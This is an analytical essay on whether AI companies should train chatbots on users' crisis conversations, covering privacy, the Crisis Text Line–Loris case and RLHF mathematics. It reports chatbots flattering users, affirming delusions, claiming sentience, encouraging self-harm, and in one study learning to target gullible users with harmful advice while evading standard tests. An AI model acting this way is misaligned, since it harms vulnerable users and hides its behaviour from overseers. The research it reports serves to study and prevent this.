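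Suppose a patient tells her therapist that she is suicidal. If the therapist discusses this with a clinical supervisor, someone new has learned of it, but the flow fits what people expect of therapy. If the therapist gives the same information to a software company, the patient and the information are the same but the recipient and the conditions are not, and most patients would probably object. Applied to chatbots, the argument goes:

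1. A use of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared it.
2. People describe a crisis to get help, and the norms of seeking help limit what others may do with the description.
3. Developing a commercial product falls outside those limits.
4. So training on a crisis conversation violates the user's privacy, even if the company has removed her name.

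A company could dispute the second premise by arguing that the user typed her message into a consumer software product, where people expect the maker to learn from how they use it, and that the norms of a therapist's office never applied.

One survey complicates the arguments on both sides. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 US ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied randomly in who received the conversations, where the recipient was, the purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the user had consented, and whether the text had been anonymised or had identifying details removed. Participants rated how appropriate and how concerning each use was.

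Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details changed participants' ratings. The type of recipient (hospital or technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that users judge a use mainly by whether it matches their reason for speaking. The results also offer little support for training on conversations by default, because consent mattered and 82% of participants called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive.

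Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may have objected to sharing the data with anyone, which would have left little room for the recipient to make a difference. Defenders of contextual integrity can also argue that a norm is more than the sum of individual preferences, as speakers did at a 2026 PrivaCI symposium on the theory, where Nissenbaum was a panellist. But defenders who argue this need another way to establish the norms of a chatbot conversation.

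### Who takes the risk and who gains

The third argument is about fairness:

1. Training on a crisis conversation exposes the user to some risk, for instance that the model will later reproduce what she wrote.
2. The company gains a better product to sell, while the user gains little that she would not have had anyway.
3. It is unfair to put people in distress at risk for someone else's profit without their agreement.
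4. So companies should not train on these conversations without it.

King stresses that general-purpose chatbot companies, unlike clinicians, have no professional duty to put users' well-being ahead of their business. A post on the medical publisher BMJ's ethics blog says that users give up a lot by handing over their data in return for support, often without realizing it. Companies already keep most business customers' chats out of training, so they can evidently do without some conversations when the customer has bargaining power.

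The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Someone who has one crisis may have another, and would then benefit from a chatbot that had learned to respond better. The size of the risk is also uncertain, since it depends on how well companies de-identify the text and how much of it models memorise.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is a US nonprofit whose trained volunteers answer texts from people in crisis. It faced much the same choice about its stored conversations years before ChatGPT existed, and it used them in several ways.

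When Crisis Text Line launched in 2013, it ranked waiting texters with a list of 50 words that its staff had chosen largely by instinct. Anyone who used one of these words in their first few messages went to the top of the queue. According to the organization's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017), the list wrongly flagged people who wrote that they were *not* suicidal, and it missed people in immediate danger who used none of the words.

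The service then trained a model on its own conversations. After each one, the volunteer recorded how serious the risk had been, and the model learned which words and phrases in the opening messages went with high risk. It used pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI = log [ P(phrase and high risk) ÷ (P(phrase) × P(high risk)) ]

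Suppose a phrase appears in 2% of conversations and 10% of conversations are high-risk. If the two were unrelated, 0.2% of conversations would be high-risk and contain the phrase. If the actual rate is 1%, it is five times the expected rate and the score is positive, so the phrase counts as a sign of risk.

On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and reduced the rate of missed cases by 13%. The service also reported 90.2% accuracy, which is harder to interpret without knowing the share of texters at imminent risk. If that share were 10%, a program that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a later model that identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and the service said it could now answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes.

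Crisis Text Line also used past conversations to train its volunteers. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), technology scholar danah boyd explains that she supported this as a founding board member because she thought it would be unethical *not* to learn from earlier texters when doing so could help later ones. She accepted the ranking model for the same reason, though she worried that its signals could be biased. The service also gave academic researchers controlled access to de-identified conversations, after review by their universities' ethics boards.

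From February 2016, the service promised researchers and the public on its website that it would not allow commercial use of the data, "Never ever ever", according to *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (Reierson, 2024). Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, found that the promise was no longer on the site by late July 2017. Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was founded that November and in January 2018 received a licence to use de-identified crisis conversations.

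Loris planned to sell software to help companies' customer service staff handle difficult conversations. Nancy Lublin was chief executive of both Loris and Crisis Text Line, which held a significant share in Loris. According to boyd, some board members saw Loris as a possible source of money for the crisis service. She voted for it because she hoped fewer people would need a crisis line if more people learned these skills.

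The service relied on a link to its terms of service (ToS), sent before each conversation, to obtain consent. Texters could have their data deleted by sending a codeword, but to learn of this they had to read the terms or ask a volunteer. "A ToS is not consent", boyd wrote, and she had assumed all along that nobody would read the terms. Reierson points out that the volunteers' words were in the data too, and that some texters were children.

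Privacy experts, politicians and members of the public objected after Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. EPIC (2022), which had previously supported sharing aggregate or scrubbed data with academic researchers, said that commercial use crossed an ethical line even if the messages were thoroughly scrubbed and the terms permitted it. *Authors' Reply* (Pisani, 2025), a defence of the academic programme by researchers who had worked on it, says that even the service's own data advisers had not known about Loris.

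Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing on 31 January, three days after the report. *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* said that the service had asked Loris to delete the data, that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020, and that the service would look for clearer ways to obtain consent. The statement did not mention any software Loris had already built with the data. boyd wrote that she would not have voted for Loris had she known what she now knew. In March, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission asked the FTC to investigate the service's consent practices.

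In *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025), chief executive Dena Trujillo says the organisation never made money from personally identifiable information and received no financial gain from the Loris arrangement. Texters still agree to the privacy policy through a link, but the policy now opens with a plain summary, and they can text DELETE to have their conversations removed.

The service relied on the same weak consent for all of these uses, yet the outcry was about Loris. Many people who condemned the transfer accepted, or at least did not attack, the use of old texts to answer the next person in danger faster. Reierson is an exception, since he also challenged the consent for academic research. If missing consent had been the main problem for most critics, they should also have objected to the ranking model. Their reaction fits contextual integrity better, because they objected when texts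 people had sent to get help were used for customer service software, but not when the texts were used to help others.

The anger over the Loris case seems to conflict with the survey by Tran and colleagues, in which purpose made no detectable difference. But other features of the case could explain the anger, such as an abandoned promise and a chief executive on both sides of the deal. The case therefore can't show how people would have reacted if the service had announced a commercial use from the start.

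A chatbot company is harder to classify because the same model can serve both crisis support and unrelated commercial uses. If OpenAI trained a model on crisis conversations, the model might answer the next suicidal user better, as Crisis Text Line's volunteers did. But OpenAI also sells that model for writing software and running customer service. A company would have a much stronger claim to the Crisis Text Line precedent if it used the conversations only for a separate system that detects or responds to crises.

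### Objections

Leaving a setting alone is poor evidence of agreement, even though most users can already opt out of training. King also told Congress that at least two of the six developers in her study did not appear to let consumers opt out at all. Making every new user choose would not fully answer the consent argument either, because someone who agreed while asking for help with a spreadsheet may not have had a suicidal crisis in mind.

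A more serious worry is that leaving the conversations out could make chatbots worse for the people who most need a good reply. Crisis Text Line's results support this: a model trained on messages from people in danger was much more reliable than the staff's instincts about what such people would write. A chatbot company that learned only from calm users might make similar mistakes.

Supporters of exclusion can reply that the results compare real texts only with a list of 50 words. They do not show that real texts collected by default would work better than examples from clinicians or from former patients who had agreed to contribute. The model also sorted messages for human volunteers and did not write the replies. The results are a good reason to allow crisis detectors to be trained on these conversations under strict limits, but a much weaker reason to train a general-purpose model on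 them.

Excluding crisis conversations is also difficult in practice, because a company must first find them by scanning everyone's chats for signs of suicidal thoughts or psychosis. Many users might find that more intrusive than having their chats used for training. In Healthcare Brew's *How safe are chatbots for health data?*, King herself said that software can pick out phone numbers fairly easily but has much more trouble with people's descriptions of their mental state. The scans would miss some crisis conversations, and outsiders could not check how many because they have no access to the data.

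Companies already scan chats for safety, so they could often use the same results to keep crisis conversations out of training data. False alarms would also do less harm than in reporting to the police. The 1% error rate in the earlier hypothetical would be intolerable if each false alarm led to a police call, but here it would only remove about 1% of ordinary users' chats from the training data. The company could therefore set the detector to flag anything doubtful.

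Scanning chats for signs of crisis still creates a new risk if the company stores the result. A label such as "possible suicidal intent" beside a user's name is itself sensitive, and a litigant could ask for it. The company could avoid this risk by dropping the chat from the training set without saving the reason.

Anvari and Wehbe propose software that would run on the user's device and sort messages into safe, personal and high-risk. They have not yet tested the software, which is meant to warn users before they overshare. A similar program could mark a chat "do not train" without sending the chatbot company a diagnosis. The mark would reveal little as long as people also used it for other reasons.

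Neither approach removes the need to train the detector, and Crisis Text Line's word list shows how badly a detector can perform when it isn't based on real messages. A ban on every kind of training would therefore be harder to enforce, because it would also prevent companies from training the detector. Making all training opt-in would avoid most of the scanning, since chats would be excluded by default. The company would still need to check for crises in the chats of users who had opted in, or ask those users again before using a particular conversation.

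### What the position has to show

One way to make the case is to show that training itself causes harm. For instance, a model might repeat a user's words, or people who know about the training might stop asking for help. Showing that crisis conversations are sensitive is not enough, because a company that stopped training on them could still store them, let staff read them and hand them to a court.

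WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing*, an opinion piece, makes the second of these claims. It asks readers whether they would have kept texting if the crisis line had replied that it would use the conversation to build a customer support tool. Many people might well have stopped, but a thought experiment cannot measure how many. The service's total of nearly 10 million conversations by 2025 cannot measure this either, because it leaves out everyone who never texted. A proper test would also have to separate the effect of knowing that a chat will be used for training from the effect of knowing that a company keeps it.

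Supporters can also argue that using someone's crisis conversation without her consent wrongs her even if nothing bad follows. They would then not need to prove that data leaked or that fewer people sought help. But they would have to say whether it was also wrong for Crisis Text Line to use people's texts, without meaningful consent, to reach later texters sooner. If they condemn that use, some people who might have been reached in time could die. If they instead allow uses that help other people in crisis and require consent for the rest, they would have to decide whether training a general-purpose chatbot counts as such help.

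## The case for training on crisis conversations

People already take suicidal thoughts and delusions to chatbots, and they will probably continue whatever companies do with the text. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who at 29 confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. For someone in her position, the chatbot's reply may be the only one she gets. That is the main reason to use past crisis conversations to improve those replies, and danah boyd made much the same argument in defending Crisis Text Line's use of old texts.

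Another part of the argument is that people in danger often don't say so. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary by itself but mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, which may have come up in another chat. Someone who invents a crisis conversation knows from the first line that it is one, and may make it too easy to recognise.

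A company training on crisis logs would probably want to replace the chatbot's original replies, since they may have been part of the problem. The argument for using real logs is therefore mostly an argument for using the user's messages, which are also the sensitive part.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors for the update it announced in October 2025. They wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of models' replies and advised on policy. OpenAI defined good and bad behaviour in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The model should respond with empathy, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs, support the user's relationships with other people and point to professional help when needed. In one of the company's examples, a user believes that passing aircraft are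 stealing his thoughts. The model takes his fear seriously but tells him plainly that no aircraft can do that.

To measure the results, OpenAI had clinicians compare more than 1,800 replies, used automated graders to score the model on difficult test conversations, and estimated how often ChatGPT still fell short with real users.

| Area | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated test score, August to October versions of GPT-5 | Estimated drop in substandard replies to real users |
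|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

The jump from 27% to 92% overstates the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, so the August version was bound to score badly. The gains were smaller on tests OpenAI was already using. For example, the score for users who expressed an intent to harm themselves rose from 87% to 93%. The estimates for real users avoid this problem, but they depend on OpenAI's own definitions and on software that has trouble finding such rare conversations. None of the figures measures what happened to the users afterwards.

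Long conversations were a known weakness, and OpenAI had said before the update that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in them. For the October tests, OpenAI built long conversations "based on real-world scenarios", picked the ones most likely to make a model fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported further gains in cases where the danger becomes clear only gradually. Safe replies improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several chats. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. ChatGPT now connects chats using "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the company keeps for a limited time. These notes may well help, but they also create a new record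 of users' crises.

### What the companies disclose about real chats

OpenAI does not say whether it trained the October model on users' crisis conversations. It lists "data from real-world conversations" among the tools it used to measure the problem, but it does not name the data it used when it "post-trained" the model, or adjusted it after pretraining. It also does not say who wrote the prompts that clinicians answered. Some could have come from users, since OpenAI trains on individual accounts by default.

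The October results are good evidence that a company can improve a chatbot's replies in a crisis, but they don't show that training on users' conversations helps. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from users' words. The clinicians' replies and clearer definitions might have been enough to produce it.

Other companies have described using real chats for testing. Anthropic takes conversations about suicide, self-harm and other struggles that users have shared through its feedback button, and has a newer model take over partway through, when the conversation has already gone wrong and the model has to recover. In separate multi-turn tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1.

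For an evaluation published in August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic helped to make these users more realistic. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reported that the labs scanned a week of chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations.

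The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other models of its generation. But the newest models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested that the user was writing about herself. The simulations therefore exposed the kind of indirect failure that supporters of real data worry about, though they cannot show how often it happens outside the test.

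### What researchers learned from 19 people's logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Some participants uploaded their logs through an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others gave theirs to the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people emotionally harmed by chatbots, which removed identifying details and passed the logs on with the participants' consent.

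The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, too many to label by hand. The researchers read through samples and drew up 28 codes for things users and chatbots did, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A Google model then applied the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 judgements, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time, though it did much worse on some codes than others. For suicidal thoughts, two researchers checked all 81 messages the model flagged and kept 69.

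Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots flattered or uncritically affirmed them in more than 70% of replies and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

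Chatbots' claims to be sentient tend to come in longer conversations. A clinician inventing test cases might well have thought of such claims, but this pattern would have been harder to guess and impossible to measure without logs. In a second paper, described by Tech Policy Press, Moore's group used the same kind of evidence to study whether the user or the chatbot drives a delusion forward. The group found that users could set off a delusion in the moment, but the chatbot helped keep it going.

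The study cannot show how common these spirals are or what causes them, because the researchers chose people who reported harm, left out logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group. Romance might lengthen a conversation, or it might develop in conversations that would have been long anyway. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is no longer available in ChatGPT.

Moore and colleagues learned all this without training a model on anyone's log, and many of their findings could also improve a chatbot without such training. They recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express romantic interest in users, and a developer could teach a model that rule with invented examples. They ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories.

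Detection is the exception. They suggest that someone could later train a classifier to recognise delusional spirals, using larger and more varied sets of logs, with safeguards against reconstructing a participant's transcript. A detector probably needs real examples, because a spiral that develops over thousands of messages is hard to reduce to a rule.

Researchers can also study the data without seeing it. In a 2026 pilot, outside groups wrote questions, and Anthropic used its own system to answer them from Claude conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR each used about 250,000 conversations, and that Anthropic released only aggregate findings.

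The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that wants more research on AI's psychological effects, compares this kind of access to Sentinel, the US drug regulator's system for monitoring medicines. In Sentinel, hospitals and insurers keep their patients' data, and researchers send queries and receive only the answers. The Center objects to deals with individual AI companies because researchers must rely on the company's goodwill and may hesitate to publish unflattering results. That is a good argument for compulsory access, but it doesn't show that a company should train on the chats.

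### Could other conversations do the job?

If clinicians, actors or volunteers could supply equally useful conversations, companies would have little reason to train on those of people who had not consented. OpenAI's clinicians have already shown that professionals can supply the replies, but the users' messages are harder to replace.

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares real, partly real and synthetic counselling conversations. The real set, ESConv, contains 1,300 text chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. The researchers used an AI model to label the emotion in each of the help-seeker's messages, then tracked how that emotion changed. The table gives some of the results. A higher rate of change means the help-seeker's emotion switched more often from one message to the next.

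| Dataset | Who produced the conversations | Rate of mood change | Mood never changed | Ended positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Help-seekers and peer supporters | 0.386 | 0.8% | 67.3% |
| AnnoMI | Professionals performing counselling sessions | 0.407 | 5.4% | 27.7% |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, with clients' words regenerated by AI | 0.335 | 0.6% | 56.9% |
| SimPsyDial | Two AI agents, starting from real posts by people seeking help | 0.330 | 1.5% | 84.2% |
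| CACTUS | One AI model, working from intake forms and therapy plans | 0.211 | 4.0% | 78.2% |
| Dual Agent | Two AI agents | 0.121 | 43.7% | 19.5% |

The synthetic sets err in different directions. In SimPsyDial nearly everyone feels better by the end, while in Dual Agent nearly half the patients stay in the same mood. A developer could correct some of this with better instructions. When Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o what a realistic recovery looks like, its simulated patients began to improve later in the conversation, and the share of positive endings rose from 53% to 58%, closer to the 67.3% in real conversations.

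They had much less success in making the two speakers respond to each other. To measure this, they used conditional mutual information:

I(X ; Y₂ | Y₁)

Here X is the counsellor's strategy, such as asking a question or offering a suggestion, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the client's levels of distress before and after it. The result measures how much information the counsellor's choice adds about the client's next state, once the current state is known. It is zero if the client would have reacted the same way to any strategy. After an adjustment for the stage of the conversation, the real chats scored 0.039 bits and GPT-4o's scored 0.007. Explicit instructions to make the speakers more responsive raised GPT-4o's score only to 0.013. Three newer models closed less than 15% of the gap.

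This weakness matters to anyone who wants to teach a chatbot which replies help. But even the real chats scored low, and they were peer-support chats between two people, not crisis conversations with a chatbot. The comparison also didn't test whether a model trained on real conversations gives better replies, which is the most important question. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which synthetic or partly synthetic data matched or beat real data on standard measures, including how well models trained on it performed as counsellors.

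Other comparisons found different gaps. *CounselTraj* (2026) describes synthetic clients as too cooperative because they tell the counsellor a great deal at the start and rarely give short answers. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (2025) found nearly the opposite in a set of trauma-therapy dialogues, where real turns were on average about six times as long as synthetic ones. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) found that emotions varied more in real sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy than in synthetic ones. There may be no single way to make a synthetic client realistic, because people behave differently when they retell a trauma aloud than when they type to a stranger.

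*CounselTraj* also points to a risk for companies that hope to disguise real chats by rewriting them. The clients in one version of PsyDial opened up too early, much like wholly synthetic clients, possibly because an AI model had regenerated their words to protect their privacy. If so, the rewriting removed some of the hesitation that makes real conversations valuable.

Donated logs keep the person's own words and come with consent, which people can give after the crisis has passed. But few people donate, and those who do may be unusual. The Center for Humane Technology points out that WildChat's chats are of uncertain origin and often involve obsolete models. Public collections also contain few relevant conversations. The medical reference service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which only 0.21%, or about 1,300, involved an identifiable person seeking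 help with a psychological problem. Many of those people would not have been in crisis.

A company could recruit far more people to donate their conversations than a university can, because it could ask its own users. Until a company tries this, nobody knows whether the donations would be too few or too skewed to train on.

### Using one person's words to help another

Even if real logs turn out to be better than every substitute, the woman who deleted her chat the morning after her crisis did not write it to improve a chatbot's replies to strangers. Those strangers might benefit, perhaps a great deal, but that alone does not entitle OpenAI to use her words.

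Medical researchers meet the same objection when they study old patient records. Eysenbach noted that ethics boards routinely waive consent when the data is de-identified. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human participants, allows a waiver if a study carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers who want identifiable records must also show that they need them in that form. The rationale for waivers is that the records already exist, patients undergo nothing new, and a study limited to patients who could be reached and agreed to take part might produce misleading results.

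Some bioethicists go further and argue from reciprocity. Ruth Faden and colleagues argued in 2013 that patients in a health system that learns from its own care have some obligation to contribute to that learning, because they benefit from what it learned by treating others. A ChatGPT user in crisis may likewise benefit from earlier users' conversations. But Faden and colleagues were writing about health care, where clinicians and hospitals have duties to the patient in return.

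The precedent fits research on chat logs better than it fits commercial training. An ethics board reviews a specific study with a stated question, and the researchers normally publish what they find. A company that adds crisis conversations to a general training set may do so without such a review, and competitors and clinicians may never learn what it found. It is also unsettled whether the risk to users is minimal.

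The hardest condition for a chatbot company to meet is that asking users for consent would be impracticable. A hospital may have to trace thousands of patients who have moved or died, whereas OpenAI could ask users in the app a week later. Some would refuse, but that matters less for training than for a study of how common suicidal thoughts are, because a model needs varied examples more than a representative sample. Refusals would matter if they removed a whole kind of conversation. For example, a user who believes that the company is spying on her is unlikely to donate her chat, and hers may be among the conversations that a chatbot handles worst.

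## What training on such conversations does to a model

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her coworkers are secretly recording her at home, and the chatbot replies that she is right to trust her instincts. She feels understood and presses the thumbs-up button. A developer could train the next model to copy that reply, or could treat her rating as evidence that the reply was good. Either would probably make the model worse for people like her. The developer could instead discard the reply and the rating, ask a clinician to answer her message, and train the model on that answer. This might make the model better, even though it starts from the same conversation.

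### Copying the replies

In supervised fine-tuning, developers make a chosen reply more probable by minimising a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(next word of the reply | everything before it)

The sum covers every word of the reply, and the loss falls as the model assigns those words a higher probability, whether the reply was kind, useless or dangerous. The model learns the reply about the coworkers as readily as it would learn a clinician's.

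Training a model on the replies in raw logs is therefore risky. Ordinary logs probably contain less flattery than the ones Moore and colleagues studied, but a developer would still have to separate the good replies from the bad.

One approach is to train only on conversations that went well. Astrin, Segal and colleagues did this in *CARE* (2026) with chats from Sahar, a suicide-prevention service for Hebrew and Arabic speakers. After each chat, Sahar's volunteer counsellors rate from 1 to 5 how well they were able to help. For each language, the researchers took 1,000 chats rated 4 or 5, removed identifying details, and used 800 to fine-tune Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They calculated the loss only on the counsellors' words.

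The researchers then used a classifier to sort replies into types, such as reflecting a person's feelings or asking an open question. On the remaining chats, the fine-tuned model produced the same type of reply as the human counsellor 53% of the time in Hebrew and 74% in Arabic, significantly more often than three models given only written instructions. Its wording was also closer to the counsellors'.

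But Astrin and colleagues acknowledge that a reply can resemble a counsellor's without being good. No clinician rated the results. In one of their examples, the original model recommended that a distressed person contact a mental health professional, a reply they describe as safe but detached. The fine-tuned model reflected the person's disappointment back to them. That suits Sahar, where the system only suggests replies and a trained counsellor decides what to send. The referral might be the better reply from a chatbot with no counsellor reviewing its replies.

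Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, found another side effect of imitation. They collected 4,455 posts from Reddit mental health forums and had GPT-4.1 merge the comments under each post into a single answer. Training two small general-purpose models on these answers raised the share of their recommendations that matched the community's from about 30% to nearly 50%.

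However, the trained models recommended practical problem-solving more often and ways to soothe distress less often, although GPT-4.1 had labelled about 71% of the training posts as expressing or seeking that kind of emotional coping. People who comment on a stranger's post may prefer to offer solutions. A model trained on their comments learns this habit too, even if the user asked for something else.

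### When users' ratings become the reward

In preference training, the developer needs raters' choices instead of a good reply to copy. The reward model, which learns to score replies from those choices, commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula. This links the difference between two scores, called rewards, to how often raters prefer one reply:

P(raters prefer agreement) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_agree − r_challenge))

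Here r_agree and r_challenge are the rewards for agreeing with the user and for challenging her. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn higher rewards without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this gives each reply a new probability:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose the chatbot has only two possible replies to the user who thinks her coworkers are recording her. One agrees with her, and the other takes her fear seriously but suggests there may be another explanation. Before training, the model agrees 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. Users in her position prefer agreement in 70% of comparisons, so the rewards differ by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33, which raises them to 0.58. The model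 now agrees 37% of the time.

If clinicians compared the same replies and preferred the challenge 90% of the time, training would divide the model's odds of agreeing by nine, and it would agree 2.7% of the time. The table gives the results for stronger training.

| Strength of training (β) | Model agrees, if users rate the replies | Model agrees, if clinicians rate the replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
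| 1 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 88% | Less than 0.01% |

Users preferred agreement in 70% of comparisons, but with β = 4, the model agrees more often than that. Training maximizes reward rather than matching the users' rate, and agreement has the higher reward every time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use these formulas to explain why training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. To see how often reward models favour agreement, they took factual questions and added a wrong answer that the user leaned towards, or had the user dispute the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score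 on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

Shapira and colleagues then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score. This made the chatbot more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less so on the others. The prompts were mostly trivia questions, so the percentages may be quite different for someone in distress. They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because that person probably shares the mistaken belief in it. They did not test this, but chatbot users who give a thumbs-up are always rating replies to their own prompts.

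By the same calculation, one round of training would only slightly change a model that already handles these conversations well. If the model in the example agreed 0.1% of the time, one round of training on users' ratings at β = 1 would raise this to 0.23%. But the effect compounds if the developer repeats the process, starting each round from the latest model. After ten rounds, the odds of agreeing would be about 4,800 times higher, and the model would agree about 83% of the time, unless some other reward counteracted the effect.

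### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

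The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In the earlier example, suppose a developer averages the clinicians' and the users' rewards. If both count equally, the model agrees less often than before training, because the clinicians' preference is stronger. Once the users' ratings make up more than about 72% of the total weight, it agrees more often. Whether adding user feedback does harm therefore depends on how heavily the developer weights it. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

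OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up ratings, so the company was partly checking the model with the same kind of feedback that had helped make it sycophantic.

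The episode is good evidence that ordinary users' ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery. It is weaker evidence of what those ratings do on their own, because OpenAI had also changed the model's memory and added fresher data. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison in which it removed only the ratings.

The ratings also came from ChatGPT users in general. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a mediocre business plan helps train a model that may later praise a delusion. Even if OpenAI had excluded every crisis conversation from the training data, the update might still have made the model worse for people in crisis.

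### How a model can single out vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to test what happens when a chatbot is trained on ratings from vulnerable people. In one of the four settings, "therapy-talk", a user describes a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and the chatbot replies once. Another model, playing the user, rates the reply. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the replies with the highest and lowest ratings, had it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

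The chatbot, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had already gone through safety training, and at first it almost always behaved appropriately in therapy-style conversations. When all the users rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, violence and theft.

Not all real users would reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers divided their simulated users into two groups. A language model wrote backgrounds that made some users gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the rest independent. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when their descriptions did not say they were gullible.

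A chatbot can learn to flatter vulnerable users even if they are a small minority. They rate it higher when it flatters them, while other users rate it higher when it challenges them, so it gets the highest reward by telling the two groups apart.

This makes the harm difficult to notice. In the 2% condition, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing in ordinary safety data, but this had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

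Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. In therapy-talk conversations, the filter removed much of the worst material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline cases. In a travel-booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began persuading people not to book.

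The experiments involved no real people, and the models were small by today's standards, although the researchers also found harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The 2% is also a share of people in therapy-like conversations, not of all chatbot users. By OpenAI's estimate, far fewer than 2% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal intent. Probably few of those users would reward a harmful reply.

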